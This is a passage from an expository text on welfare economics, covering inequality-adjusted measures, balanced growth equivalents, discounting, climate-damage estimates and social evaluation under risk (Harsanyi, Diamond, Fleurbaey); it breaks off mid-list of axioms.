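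The World Bank describes the measure as giving a person with half the income "double the importance". This holds for percentage gains, but an extra dollar counts four times as much for a person on $7 a day as for one on $14, compared with twice as much under log utility. Very low incomes therefore have a large effect on the measure. In a 2026 presentation, Kraay and colleagues, who designed the measure, counted any income below $0.25 a day as $0.25, which still gives a person below that level a factor of 100 at the $25 standard.

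They chose this form for its simplicity. In EconLit, a database of economic research, they found 61,493 documents that mention average income and 744 that mention the Atkinson index. In *Simple Distribution Sensitive Welfare Measures*, Kraay, Lakner and colleagues (2025) then set two conditions for a simple measure. It must be a plain average of one number per person, so that a country's figure is the population-weighted average of its regions' figures, and it must be in units of income. They prove that only mean income meets both conditions, and mean income ignores inequality. If the measure may also be a ratio of two incomes, with a single reference income, the prosperity gap is the only one that registers every transfer from richer to poorer.

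The theorem implies that a log planner must give up either a familiar unit or simple averaging. The average log is a plain average over people, but few readers understand its unit, the log point. The geometric mean is in dollars, but a country's geometric mean is not the ordinary weighted average of its regions' geometric means. The theorem is no reason to think that ε = 2 is ethically right, however. Its motivation is ease of communication, and Kraay and colleagues acknowledge that simplicity restricts the ethical choice.

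### Unweighted cost–benefit analysis

The plainest absolute criterion is unweighted cost–benefit analysis, which adds up everyone's gains and losses in money and favours the policy with the largest total. (Some governments add weights for income.) It corresponds to setting both ε and κ at zero. This table shows which policy each criterion selects, taking the two futures as equally likely where a criterion needs probabilities:

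| Criterion | Original outcomes | Four times as high | 100 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted cost–benefit analysis | P | P | P |
| Minimax regret in money | P | P | P |
| Kolm–Pollak EDE, κ = 0.01 | P | Q | P |
| Log EDE | Q | Q | P |
| Minimax regret in ratios | Q | Q | P |
| Prosperity gap | Q | Q | P |
| Maximin | Q | Q | Q |

The rankings given by unweighted analysis and maximin don't change when all outcomes are multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same amount. This is because both criteria are extreme. Unweighted analysis ignores the spread of outcomes, and maximin ignores every outcome except the lowest.

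The traditional defence of the unweighted sum comes from Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who argued in 1939 that a policy is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. They hoped to avoid comparing utility between people. In *Social Planning under Uncertainty*, Manski (2023) calls these payments "fictional redistributions" and quotes John Chipman and James Moore's 1978 verdict that the programme "must be considered a failure". He also notes that studies of climate policy often maximise the discounted value of world output, which counts a dollar equally whoever receives it. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) writes that applied benefit–cost analyses commonly assume the planner knows enough about each policy's consequences to identify the best one.

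Still, there is a good argument for measuring gains in money when the government can redistribute. Suppose that two projects cost the same. One raises the incomes of 5,000 people from 1,000 to 1,100, and the other raises the incomes of 2,000 people from 20,000 to 21,000. The first adds 0.5 million to total income, and the second adds 2 million. A planner with logarithmic utility who looks only at the projects prefers the first, because it raises the sum of log incomes by 477, compared with 98 for the second.

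But the government could build the second project, tax half of the gains and share the money among the 5,000 poorer people. The poorer people would then have 1,200 each, compared with 1,100 under the first project, and the richer group would have 20,500 each instead of 20,000. Everyone would be better off, so a planner with any ε should prefer this combination to the first project. This could be true even if much of the money were lost in the transfer. If the government taxed all of the gains and only a quarter of the money reached the poorer people, both groups would be exactly as well off as under the first project.

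A larger total leaves more money to share, but this argument works only if the government actually makes the transfer. Kaldor and Hicks asked only whether the transfer was possible. Without it, the second project leaves 5,000 people on 1,000 each, so a planner using logarithmic utility should build the first.

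## Comparing policies that unfold over time

Public projects often cost money for years before anyone benefits, so a planner has to compare whole paths of consumption. To extend Atkinson's method to this case, the planner averages utility over years as well as over people and possible futures, and then looks for a simple path that would be equally good.

### The balanced growth equivalent

Mirrlees and Stern (1972), in *Fairly Good Plans*, used a consumption path that grows at a constant rate as their standard, because a constant level would be an odd one for a growing economy. The balanced growth equivalent (BGE) of a policy is the starting level of consumption that, if it grew at this rate with certainty, would be as good as the path the policy produces. A policy that raises the BGE by 3% is as good as 3% more consumption in every year.

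Mirrlees and Stern measured welfare in units of consumption instead of "social utils", as Lucas did three decades later, because they wanted to know which policies and lines of economic research deserved attention. For broad questions such as the national savings rate or the control of foreign trade, they suggested looking for a gain of at least 1% in the BGE before working out a detailed proposal. They based this threshold on their impression that many unexplored policies could achieve gains that large.

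They tested the measure on the elaborate plans that economists in their field were devising for how much a country should save each year. In twelve model economies, the best plan raised the BGE by at most about 0.3% compared with the best constant savings rate. A poorly chosen constant rate could lower the BGE by much more. In one example, the best plan had a BGE of 113.3% of initial output. Saving half of all income forever, which gives the highest long-run consumption, had a BGE of only 105% because people give up so much consumption in the early years.

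### The logarithmic form

Suppose that the planner gives year t a weight proportional to exp(−δt), where δ is the utility discount rate. A path that starts at B and grows at rate α has a log of log B + αt in year t. Under log utility, the BGE is the B that makes the weighted average of these logs equal to the policy's own average:

log(BGE) = weighted average over years of (expected log consumption − αt)

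When the planner subtracts one policy's log BGE from another's, the αt terms cancel:

log(BGE of A ÷ BGE of B) = weighted average over years of expected log(consumption under A ÷ consumption under B)

The planner therefore needs only the ratio between the two policies in each year and each possible future.

Consider a project that costs 1% of consumption for 20 years and then adds 2% for ever. The yearly log ratio is −0.01005 at first and 0.0198 afterwards. With no end date, the first 20 years have a share of 1 − exp(−20δ) in the total weight, so the project's value depends on δ as follows:

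| Utility discount rate | Weight of the first 20 years | Change in the BGE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | +1.94% |
| 1% | 18% | +1.45% |
| 2% | 33% | +1.00% |
| 5% | 63% | +0.09% |
| 6% | 70% | −0.11% |

The project breaks even at a rate of about 5.4%. By the 1% rule of thumb, it deserves a detailed study if δ is 1% but little further attention if δ is 5%.

When outcomes are uncertain, the comparison uses the expected log of consumption. Suppose that after 20 years the project has an even chance of raising consumption by 22% or lowering it by 18%. The mean gain is still 2%, but the expected log ratio is only 0.0002, so at a δ of 1% the project lowers the BGE by 0.17%.

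Permanent changes in growth have much larger effects. If a policy permanently raises consumption growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, the log ratio rises by 0.001 each year, and its weighted average is 0.001 ÷ δ. The BGE rises by 10.5% at a δ of 1% and by 2% at a δ of 5%.

Many philosophers and economists think that δ should be zero, because a person's wellbeing matters equally whenever they live. In 1928, Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". But if δ is zero and the future has no end, any finite period has a negligible share of the weight. The project above would then be worth its full 2%, even if it halved consumption for the first thousand years. Mirrlees and Stern describe a borderline case in which a path's value depends only on where it ends up in the long run. A planner can avoid this result by setting an end date or by allowing for a small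 yearly chance of human extinction, which has the same effect as a small δ.

### When baseline growth matters

The project's value under log utility does not depend on how fast the economy would have grown without it. At other values of ε it does, because the weight on a given percentage change in year t is then proportional to

exp(−(δ + (ε − 1) × g) × t)

where g is the baseline growth rate of consumption. Under log utility, a gain of 2% is worth the same however rich people have become. With ε above 1 it is worth less to richer people, so faster growth makes later gains count for less. With ε below 1, faster growth makes them count for more.

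A net present value in money converts future sums to today's terms at a fixed rate of interest and adds them up. This table applies it to the project at a rate of 5%, alongside the change in the BGE at a δ of 1%:

| Baseline growth | BGE, ε = 0.5 | BGE, ε = 1 | BGE, ε = 2 | Net present value, as a share of the first year's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1.45% | +1.45% | +1.44% | 2% |
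| 1% | +1.71% | +1.45% | +0.99% | 9% |
| 2% | +2.00% | +1.45% | +0.62% | 22% |

The net present value rises tenfold as growth goes from zero to 2%, although the project's percentage effects stay the same. An analyst who uses net present value must therefore forecast growth for as long as the project lasts. At ε = 0.5 and 2% growth, the weights no longer decline over time. This is the borderline case again, so the 20 years of costs do not affect the result.

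Baseline growth cancels under log utility only if the policy changes consumption by percentages that don't depend on growth. A dam that saves the same sum of money every year saves a shrinking share of consumption as the economy grows, so a planner with log utility still needs a growth forecast to value it.

### The Stern Review

Economists largely ignored the BGE for more than thirty years. In 2006 the British government published *The Economics of Climate Change*, a review led by Nicholas Stern, one of the measure's two inventors. Its main conclusion was that unchecked climate change would reduce welfare by as much as a permanent loss of 5 to 20% of income. These percentages refer to the level of income, not its yearly growth. In an economy growing at 2% a year, a permanent loss of 5% would set income back about two and a half years, and a loss of 20% about eleven years.

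The Review used log utility and a δ of 0.1%, which it justified by the risk of human extinction. It measured welfare using global consumption per head and compared a world with climate change to a world without it.

Anthoff and Tol (2008), in *The Impact of Climate Change on the Balanced-Growth-Equivalent*, redid the calculation with a different climate-economy model, FUND, which has 16 world regions and runs to 2300. They also supplied definitions that they found missing from the Review. The certainty- and balanced growth equivalent is the starting level of consumption that, growing steadily and without risk, gives the same expected welfare as an uncertain path. The certainty-, equity- and balanced growth equivalent also requires every region to have the same consumption per head, so it combines Atkinson's EDE with the BGE. They weighted each year by its population and assumed that policy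 does not affect population. They noted that the growth rate of the hypothetical steady path cancels at every ε. In the abstract, they made the stronger claim that the change in the BGE is independent of the assumed scenario of income per head, but their own estimates of damage differ widely between scenarios.

Treating regions separately can greatly change the measured loss. A single world average weights each region's percentage loss by its share of world consumption (a plutocratic weight), while averaging the logs of regional consumption weights it by the region's share of world population (a democratic weight). Suppose a region has 20% of the world's people and 2% of its consumption, and loses a tenth of that consumption. The world average falls by only 0.2%, but the EDE across regions falls by 2.1%.

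For the Review's preferred scenario of emissions and growth, and with δ at 0.1%, Anthoff and Tol estimate these rises in the BGE relative to a world with climate change and no climate policy:

| | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World average, all damage removed at no cost | 3.38% | 2.46% | 1.52% |
| World average, best carbon tax | 1.35% | 0.85% | 0.40% |
| Separate regions, all damage removed at no cost | 10.18% | 48.38% | 1,101% |
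| Separate regions, best carbon tax | 4.46% | 38.62% | 1,019% |

The figure most comparable with the Review's is 3.38%, or a 3.3% loss measured from the undamaged world, which is below the bottom of the Review's range. Anthoff and Tol attribute the difference mainly to the models. In FUND, modest warming benefits some regions, and countries become less vulnerable as they grow richer. In PAGE, the model behind the Review, warming never brings a net global benefit and vulnerability stays constant.

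Total damage at ε = 1 is three times as high when regions are modelled separately. The Review had guessed that regional detail might add about a quarter. Anthoff and Tol attribute the increase to FUND generally putting the worst damage in poor regions. Their regions are still averages, so all these figures omit inequality between people within a region.

A higher ε lowers the damage in the world-average version and raises it in the regional one, because it makes the planner care less about a richer future but more about risk and poor regions. The first effect dominates in the world-average version, and the other two dominate in the regional one. The very large regional figures at ε = 2 come from simulations in which some regions' consumption falls close to zero.

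### Total damage and feasible gains

Anthoff and Tol's main complaint is that the Review measured the total damage from climate change instead of the difference between policies. No government can remove all of that damage, least of all at no cost, so the total does not show how much any decision would achieve. Mirrlees and Stern had designed the BGE to compare actual policies.

Anthoff and Tol therefore looked for the best carbon tax that is the same everywhere and rises at the rate of interest. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.1%, the tax's net gain is 40% of the total damage in the world-average version and 44% in the regional one. At δ = 1%, these shares fall to 25% and 29%. A planner who took the Review's 5 to 20% as the benefit of climate policy would overstate the case for it.

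The gain from a policy and the best size of that policy can also change by very different amounts. Switching from the world average to separate regions more than triples the gain from the best tax at ε = 1, but raises the tax only from about $41 to $51 per tonne of carbon in 2000. The regional version also gives extra weight to the costs of cutting emissions that poor regions bear.

Their argument for studying feasible policies does not depend on their numbers, which come from an old model in which climate policy could do little to make clean technology cheaper. The model, FUND, also stops in 2300, which affects the numbers. With δ at 0.1%, a constant population and no end date, about three quarters of the total weight would fall after that year.

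### The Ramsey rule

Government analysts usually discount money instead of calculating a BGE. The Ramsey rule gives the rate they should use if they accept a power or log utility function. An extra unit of consumption in year t has a value of exp(−δt) × c^(−ε), where c is consumption in that year. If consumption grows at rate g, this value falls each year at the rate

r = δ + ε × g

The first term discounts later utility because it is later, and the second discounts later money because people will be richer. With δ at 1%, growth at 2% and ε at 1, the discount rate is 3%, and an extra unit in 50 years is worth 22% of a unit today. At ε = 2, the rate is 5% and the same extra unit is worth 8% of a unit today.

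A net present value calculated at this rate agrees with the BGE for small projects. With δ at 1% and ε at 1, the project that lowers consumption by 1% for 20 years and raises it by 2% thereafter has a net present value of 146% of the first year's consumption. This holds whatever the growth rate, because the discount rate rises by the same amount as growth. Dividing the net present value by the present value of all consumption, which is 100 times the first year's, gives 1.46%, almost the same as the 1.45% rise in the BGE.

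The standard rule uses growth in average consumption, which can rise quickly while most people gain little. Emmerling and colleagues replace it with the growth of the EDE:

r = δ + ε × growth of the EDE

With lognormal incomes, the growth of the EDE is the growth of the mean plus ε times the gap between median and mean growth. The rate then becomes

r = δ + ε × mean growth + ε² × (median growth − mean growth)

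At ε = 1, the discount rate simplifies to δ plus the growth rate of the median. If inequality is rising, median growth is below mean growth and the discount rate falls, so future benefits count for more.

Emmerling and colleagues calculated the adjustment for 25 countries from past income data. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

| | United Kingdom, 1979–2010 | Spain, 1980–2010 | United States, 1979–2013 |
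|---|---|---|---|
| Mean growth | 2.37 | 2.21 | 0.77 |
| Median growth | 2.15 | 2.36 | 0.49 |
| Adjustment, ε = 1 | −0.22 | +0.15 | −0.28 |
| Adjustment, ε = 2 | −0.88 | +0.61 | −1.11 |

The median grew more slowly than the mean in 15 countries and faster in 10. Reducing the discount rate by 0.22 percentage points raises the present value of a benefit a century away by about 25%. At ε = 2, the British adjustment multiplies that value by 2.4.

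Emmerling and colleagues anticipate the objection that a government would have to include a forecast of inequality in its appraisals, and that opponents could use this forecast against it. They reply that British appraisals already assume 2% growth, that this assumption is no less political, and that analysts can base both forecasts on past data. As a compromise, they suggest using the adjusted rate only for sensitivity analysis.

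The right discount rate also depends on who receives the benefits. Emmerling and colleagues assume that everyone shares them equally, but their formula is not exact if equal shares are equal sums of money. Suppose that two people have incomes of 10 and 40, which later become 10 and 90, and ignore δ. Under log utility, giving each of them 1 later is worth 89% as much as giving each of them 1 now, because the poorer person's income has not grown. Discounting by the growth of the EDE, which rises from 20 to 30, gives 67%. Discounting by the growth of the mean gives 50%, which would be correct if the two people shared the benefit in proportion to their incomes.

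The formula is exact when analysts have already expressed the benefits as changes in the EDE. If everyone instead receives the same sum of money and incomes are lognormal, the adjustment at ε = 1 should be twice as large, or −0.44 points for the United Kingdom. If benefits are proportional to income, the adjustment should be zero.

### A discount rate equal to the growth rate

The Ramsey rule is only as reliable as the estimate of ε. Mertens and Rubinchik (2006), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Discount Rate for Cost-Benefit Analysis*, interpret ε as people's aversion to risk. Published estimates of that aversion range from single digits to three digits. Even a value of 3, with American growth at 2 to 2.5%, gives a rate of 6 to 7% when δ is zero. At 6.5%, a benefit a century away is discounted to less than a five-hundredth of its value. Mertens and Rubinchik do not accept this as a fair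 interpretation of treating generations equally.

They propose relative utilitarianism, which Amrita Dhillon and Mertens had published in 1999. It rescales each person's utility so that their worst feasible policy scores 0 and their best scores 1, then adds the scores. Suppose one generation would consume 10 units and a later one 20, policy can raise or lower any generation's consumption by 10%, and everyone's ε is 2. Before rescaling, an extra unit is worth a quarter as much to the later generation as to the earlier one. But the later generation's utility also varies only half as much between its worst and best policies, so rescaling doubles its weight. The extra unit is then worth half as much to the later generation, which consumes twice as much.

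This cancellation works for any ε. Marginal utility is proportional to c^(−ε) and the range of utility to c^(1−ε), so the first divided by the second is proportional to 1/c. The value of an extra unit therefore falls at the rate consumption grows, which is about 2% a year in the United States. A planner with log utility and a δ of zero would discount at the same rate.

The published version, *Intergenerational Equity and the Discount Rate for Policy Analysis*, derives the same rate from a separate principle, that lives in different generations have equal value. In the simplest case, the sum people would spend to save a life rises in line with income. If income grows at 2% a year, that sum doubles in about 35 years. Discounting money at 2% cancels the increase, so saving a life 35 years from now has the same present value as saving one today.

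The result assumes that policies raise or lower consumption without changing its growth rate, and that the range of feasible policies is the same percentage of income in every generation. Mertens and Rubinchik also show, in *Discounting and welfare evaluation of policies*, that a welfare measure can be a net present value only when the baseline is stationary, which in a growing economy means steady growth. A planner who fears that climate change could end steady growth therefore cannot rely on the rule. The rule is also open to an ethical objection, because someone who accepts ε = 2 as a judgement about the value of money to rich and poor generations has no obvious reason to double the later generation's weight merely because policy affects its utility less.

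### The cost of business cycles

Robert Lucas used the same kind of comparison to ask how much people lose from booms and recessions. Lucas imagined a consumer whose consumption fluctuates around a steady trend, and calculated how much more consumption would make that consumer as well off as a perfectly smooth path with the same mean. If the fluctuations are lognormal and σ² is the variance of log consumption around its trend, the answer is approximately

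gain from removing fluctuations = ε × σ² ÷ 2

At ε = 1 this is half the variance, which equals the mean log deviation of a lognormal distribution. The log ratio is the same in every year, so neither δ nor baseline growth affects the answer.

American consumption per head between 1947 and 2001 had a standard deviation of 0.032 around its trend, so the gain is about 0.05% of consumption, or $20 a year for someone who consumes $40,000. Even at ε = 4, the gain is only 0.2%. Lucas compared it with the gain from ending 10% inflation, which he had estimated at 1% of income, and concluded that better long-run policies offered far larger gains than further efforts to smooth the economy.

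The main objection is that average consumption doesn't show how unevenly recessions affect people. Suppose a recession lowers average consumption by 2%. The EDE under log utility falls by 2% if everyone loses 2%, but by 3.9% if one person in forty loses 80% and everyone else loses nothing. A planner who takes the log of average consumption would rate these two recessions as equally bad.

In response to this objection, Lucas reviewed models that follow individual households. In one by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, which also uses log utility, removing the business cycle is worth about 0.1% of consumption on average. But unemployed people with little wealth gain the equivalent of a permanent 4% increase in consumption, the very wealthy gain up to 2%, and a large middle group loses. The average gives each person's percentage gain the same weight, so a large benefit to a small group barely raises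 it.

Kjetil Storesletten and colleagues found larger average gains, 0.6% at ε = 2 and 2.5% at ε = 4. In their model, recessions make individual earnings riskier, and an unlucky young worker can suffer the effects throughout their best working years. Lucas thought that accepting this view would raise the estimated cost only about fivefold. His estimate also reflects the relatively calm decades after the Second World War. Barro includes rare disasters such as wars and finds that society would give up about 20% of GDP each year to eliminate them.

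## Individual risk and inequality between people

A planner who averages log utility makes no distinction between a risk that one person runs and a gap between two people. Suppose that a coin toss will decide which of two futures Ann and Bob live in, and compare three lotteries over their incomes:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann 10, Bob 40 | Ann 40, Bob 10 |
| Lottery 2 | Ann 10, Bob 10 | Ann 40, Bob 40 |
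| Lottery 3 | Ann 10, Bob 40 | Ann 10, Bob 40 |

Each lottery contains two tens and two forties, and each of these counts for a quarter of the average. The EDE under log utility is therefore 20 for all three, and they would also tie at any other ε. But lottery 2 exposes both people to risk and always leaves them equal, while lottery 3 gives them unequal outcomes that are known in advance. Lottery 1 always leaves one person much poorer than the other, though both have the same chance of being the richer one.

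### Harsanyi's argument for averaging

The economist John Harsanyi gave two reasons for treating risk and inequality alike. In the first, from 1953, he proposed that an impartial judge should choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. For this judge, Ann's and Bob's incomes in the two futures are four equally likely results of one gamble, so inequality is a kind of risk. The philosopher John Rawls and others denied that not knowing who one will be justifies equal probabilities. It is also unclear whose attitude to risk the judge should have, and judges with different attitudes would average different utility functions.

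The second argument, from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), does without the imaginary judge. It has three premises, which Mongin and Pivato set out in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*:

1. Each person's preferences between risky prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
2. The planner's preferences satisfy them too.
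3. The planner follows the Pareto principle. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the planner, and if some people prefer the first and nobody prefers the second, the planner prefers the first.

Harsanyi proved that the planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities, up to a constant:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

The third premise implies that the planner's utility depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two prospects averages each person's expected utility, and the second premise implies that it also averages the planner's utility. A function that always preserves averages is a straight-line function, which gives the weighted sum. The third premise also makes the weights positive.

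To arrive at average log utility, the planner must also assume that everyone has log utility over their own income and that the weights are equal. Harsanyi later made the weights equal by choosing suitable units for each person's utility, but Mongin and Pivato point out that nothing in the theorem justifies that choice.

The theorem also ties the planner's view of inequality to people's attitudes to risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, find this unappealing even when everyone has the same attitude, and the link becomes stranger when attitudes differ. If Ann has log utility, Bob has square-root utility and the weights are equal, the planner prefers giving Ann 24 and Bob 26 to giving each of them 25. Bob gets more only because he minds risk less. Other weights only change the income above which the planner favours Bob.

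Amartya Sen raised a different objection. Suppose Ann is indifferent between a certain 20 and an even chance of 10 or 40. Log utility then describes her choices between gambles, but it does not follow that going from 10 to 20 adds as much to her well-being as going from 20 to 40. If her well-being is proportional to her income, a planner who adds up logs is adding up a concave function of well-being. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, call such a rule prioritarian rather than utilitarian, because it gives priority to gains for people who are worse off. Mongin and Pivato accept the logic of Sen's objection but note that further axioms could establish the link between choice and well-being. They add that critics have often treated the gap in the proof as if it showed the conclusion to be false.

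The argument also requires people to agree on probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bob each have 20 and log utility, and they bet 10 on the coin. Ann is 80% sure of heads and Bob is 80% sure of tails. Each values the bet as much as a certain 24.1, so under the Pareto principle the planner should approve of it. But one will end up with 30 and the other with 10, so the EDE will be 17.3 whichever way the coin lands. Philippe Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity. He proved that when two people's utility functions differ, Harsanyi's three premises contradict each other unless the two hold identical probabilities.

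### Diamond's objection

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise. He thought a planner should prefer lottery 1 to lottery 3 because lottery 1 gives the loser a "fair shake". Expected utility rules this preference out. An impartial planner finds lottery 3 as good as its mirror image, in which Ann always gets 40 and Bob always gets 10. Lottery 1 is a coin toss between the two, and under expected utility a toss between equally good options is exactly as good as either one.

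Harsanyi replied that a planner should meet ordinary standards of rationality. Sen answered that this assumes what is in dispute, since Diamond's example tests those standards. The economist Mark Machina gives a family version of the example, in which a mother with one present and two children would rather draw lots than choose a child, and few people would call her irrational.

Harsanyi's better reply was that Diamond leaves out an earlier lottery, the "great lottery of life", in which Ann and Bob could each have had the other's place. On this view, lottery 3 also gave each of them a chance. This defence of lottery 3 is hard to accept, because nobody actually drew lots for those places and a planner can think that a real coin toss is fairer than an imaginary one.

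The philosopher John Broome proposed keeping expected utility and counting fairness as part of the outcome. On this view, having 10 after a fair draw is better than having 10 without one. If a fair chance is worth as much to each person as 5% more income, lottery 1 has an EDE of 21 and ranks above lottery 3 without violating any of Harsanyi's premises. But the planner must then decide how much income fairness is worth, and income figures alone no longer describe the outcome.

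### Two orders of calculation

A planner can also give weight to people's chances by changing the order of the calculation. In an ex ante evaluation, the planner first assesses each person's prospects before the uncertainty is resolved, then measures how unequal those prospects are. In an ex post evaluation, the planner starts with the inequality in each possible future.

To separate the two, take income itself as the measure of well-being, so that an even chance of 10 or 40 is worth 25 to the person who faces it. The planner still uses the geometric mean to allow for inequality:

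| | All four logs together | Each person's mean, then the EDE | EDE in each future, then the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Lottery 2 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Lottery 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The ex ante planner in the second column agrees with Diamond, but ranks lottery 1 above a fourth option that gives both people 24 for certain, by 25 to 24. Yet lottery 1 is certain to leave one person with 10 and the other with 40, a result the same planner would value at only 20. So the planner prefers a lottery that is sure to end in a situation the planner considers worse than the fourth option. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) gives the example of a change in climate that will badly harm either the high latitudes or the low ones. If everyone's expected well-being stays the same, an ex ante planner considers the change harmless, even though both possible results are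 much worse than no change.

Averaging all four logs has the opposite fault. A planner who does this values lottery 2 at only 20, and so prefers 24 for everyone. But both people would rather have the lottery, which is worth 25 to each of them and creates no inequality between them. The planner overrides their attitude to risk without making them any more equal.

Both faults arise because the planner is more averse to inequality than Ann and Bob are to risk. If Ann and Bob have log utility too, an even chance of 10 or 40 is worth 20 to each of them, and all three ways of calculating give 20 for every lottery. If the planner's ε for inequality is then raised to 2, the order of calculation matters again. The ex ante values become 20, 20 and 16, and the ex post values 16, 20 and 16. Treating the two kinds of spread alike therefore avoids both objections only if risk aversion and inequality aversion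 are equal, which they were not for most participants in the 2025 survey on life satisfaction.

### Tossing the coin again

Critics including Roger Myerson, Broome and Peter Hammond have argued that ex ante rules are inconsistent over time. Suppose the ex ante planner chooses lottery 1 and the coin lands heads, so Bob is due to get 40. If the planner pays out, Ann and Bob will be in the position of lottery 3, which is worth 20. Another toss would put them back in lottery 1, which is worth 25. The planner should therefore toss again, and because the same reasoning applies after every toss, should never pay out.

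Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal replied in 1992 that a planner can take the past into account. If the planner calculates everyone's prospects from before the first toss, Ann has already had her fair chance and there is no reason to give her a second one. This removes the inconsistency and fits how people treat real draws. But the planner now needs a record of past chances as well as a list of present options, and has to decide which moment to calculate prospects from. A planner who chose the moment before birth would be using Harsanyi's lottery of life and would have no reason to toss a coin.

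### Fleurbaey's rule

Marc Fleurbaey, a French economist, looked for a rule that is averse to inequality but has neither of the faults above. He takes the probabilities as given and assumes that expected well-being correctly measures each person's interests. His axioms are:

- **Dominance.** If one prospect leads to a better situation than another in every future, it is better. (A version with "at least as good" in both places also works.)
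- **Weak Pareto for equal risk.** If two prospects both leave everyone equally well off in each future, the one with the higher expected well-being for everyone is better.
- **Weak Pareto for no risk.** If two prospects are both certain, and everyone is better off in the first, the first is better.

With a continuity condition, a planner who accepts these axioms must rank prospects by their expected equally distributed equivalent:

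value = p₁ × EDE in future 1 + p₂ × EDE in future 2 + …

In the proof, the planner first replaces the distribution in each future with one where everyone has its EDE. Dominance and continuity allow this because the replacement is exactly as good. The resulting prospect has no inequality in any future, and the axiom for equal risk ranks such prospects by their expected value.

If the EDE is the geometric mean, this is the last column of the table. But other EDEs also satisfy the theorem's axioms, even the plain average. A planner who measures well-being by log income and averages it therefore satisfies them all. The three-way tie is a fault by Fleurbaey's standards only if something other than log income measures well-being.

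Diamond would still object, because Fleurbaey's planner finds lotteries 1 and 3 equally good. Fleurbaey sets this objection aside by assuming, as Broome does, that the figures for well-being already include the value of fair chances. Averaging the ex ante and ex post values would also satisfy Diamond. The averages for lotteries 1, 2 and 3 are 22.5, 25 and 20, so lottery 1 ranks between the other two. Fleurbaey objects that such compromises combine the drawbacks of both approaches. A planner who used this average would prefer lottery 1 to a certain 22 for everyone, even though lottery 1 leads to an EDE of 20 in both futures.

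### What the rule gives up

Fleurbaey's planner would rather give everyone a certain 24 than choose lottery 1, although Ann and Bob each expect 25 from the lottery. This violates the Pareto principle as applied to prospects. Fleurbaey defends the choice by pointing out that the planner already knows lottery 1 will leave one person with 10 and the other with 40, and doesn't know only who will get which. Ann and Bob both favour the lottery because neither knows who will lose. The eventual loser would choose the 24 if informed, and Fleurbaey gives priority to that informed preference. In lottery 2, the planner knows no more than Ann and Bob about the outcome, and so has no grounds to overrule them.

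This is a good defence for lottery 1, but not for every case in which the rule overrides people's preferences. Suppose that Bob always gets 40, and that Ann can have either an even chance of 10 or 20, or a certain 14.8. The gamble gives Ann 15 on average, does not affect Bob, and leaves Ann poorer than Bob either way. A planner who uses the geometric mean still chooses the certain 14.8, because it gives a geometric mean of 24.3, while the gamble gives 24.1 on average. Fleurbaey shows that a planner must weight people by rank, as the Gini coefficient does, if the planner accepts continuity, treats people alike, and wants to respect their preferences whenever a risk cannot change who is better off than whom. Weights of three quarters for the poorer person and one quarter for the richer would favour Ann's gamble.

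The most serious difficulty concerns risks that only some people face. Take three options:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ann 20, Bob 20 | Ann 20, Bob 20 |
| B | Ann 39, Bob 20 | Ann 3, Bob 20 |
| C | Ann 29, Bob 29 | Ann 9, Bob 9 |

Moving from A to B raises Ann's expected income from 20 to 21 and leaves Bob's unchanged, so it seems that the planner should let her take the risk. A is better than C, since neither has any inequality and C gives each person an expected income of only 19. B should therefore be better than C. But C has the higher EDE in both futures (29 against 27.9, and 9 against 7.7), so by dominance C is at least as good as B.

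These steps can't all hold, and Fleurbaey's rule drops the first, which ranks A above B. He proves that a planner who keeps that step and dominance must rank prospects by a weighted sum of expected well-being, with no aversion to inequality in well-being. He calls this a "quite serious challenge" to his own approach and to inequality aversion in general.

In practice, most of the people who face no risk are dead. If the planner includes past generations, their number affects decisions about the living. Suppose that a hundred people have ever lived, ninety are dead, and the ten survivors share a single gamble with an even chance of 10 or 40 each. If the planner counts only the living, the gamble is as good as a certain 25 for each survivor. Using the geometric mean of all hundred incomes lowers this to 20.5, because the rule then evaluates the shared risk as a utility function with ε = 0.9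 would. Leaving out the dead avoids this, but then the evaluation changes as people die.

Fleurbaey replies that it is reasonable for people to avoid risks that could leave them worse off than their ancestors. That may justify some versions of his rule, but it does not justify the geometric mean, because there the incomes of the dead cancel out and only their number matters. He also argues that few real decisions affect future generations alone, so leaving out the dead would rarely cause a serious inconsistency.

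His rule also favours risks that affect everyone together. If Ann and Bob each tossed their own coin for 10 or 40, the expected EDE would be 22.5, between 20 for lottery 1 and 25 for lottery 2. Some people take the opposite view and would pay extra to prevent catastrophes in which everyone loses at once. Fleurbaey suspects that their real concern is the survival of later generations, which a complete evaluation would count separately. Adler and colleagues note that people generally regard a plane crash as worse than the same number of separate deaths, but the surveys they cite found no public support for valuing each life saved from a catastrophe more highly.

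### Unequal opportunities and the logarithm

A recent theorem derives log utility from a concern about unequal chances. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, divide a population into types, which are groups that differ in circumstances people do not choose, such as their parents' income. Each type has its own distribution of incomes, which represents the opportunities of the people in it. The basic theorem covers three or more types of equal size and positive incomes within a fixed range. The planner must be able to rank all the possibilities consistently and without sudden jumps. Seven axioms follow:

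1. If every type's distribution is at least as good under one policy as under another, the first policy is at least as good, and it is better if any type's distribution is better. (The planner compares two distributions by asking which would be better if every type had it.)
2. A type with the same distribution under both policies does not affect their ranking.
3. Exchanging distributions between types changes nothing.
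4. Giving two types an equal mixture of their two distributions is never worse than leaving them as they are.
5. Suppose that under both policies the planner replaces the same share of every type's distribution with one common distribution. The ranking does not depend on which common distribution the planner uses.
6. If all types have the same distribution, moving some people to a higher income is an improvement.
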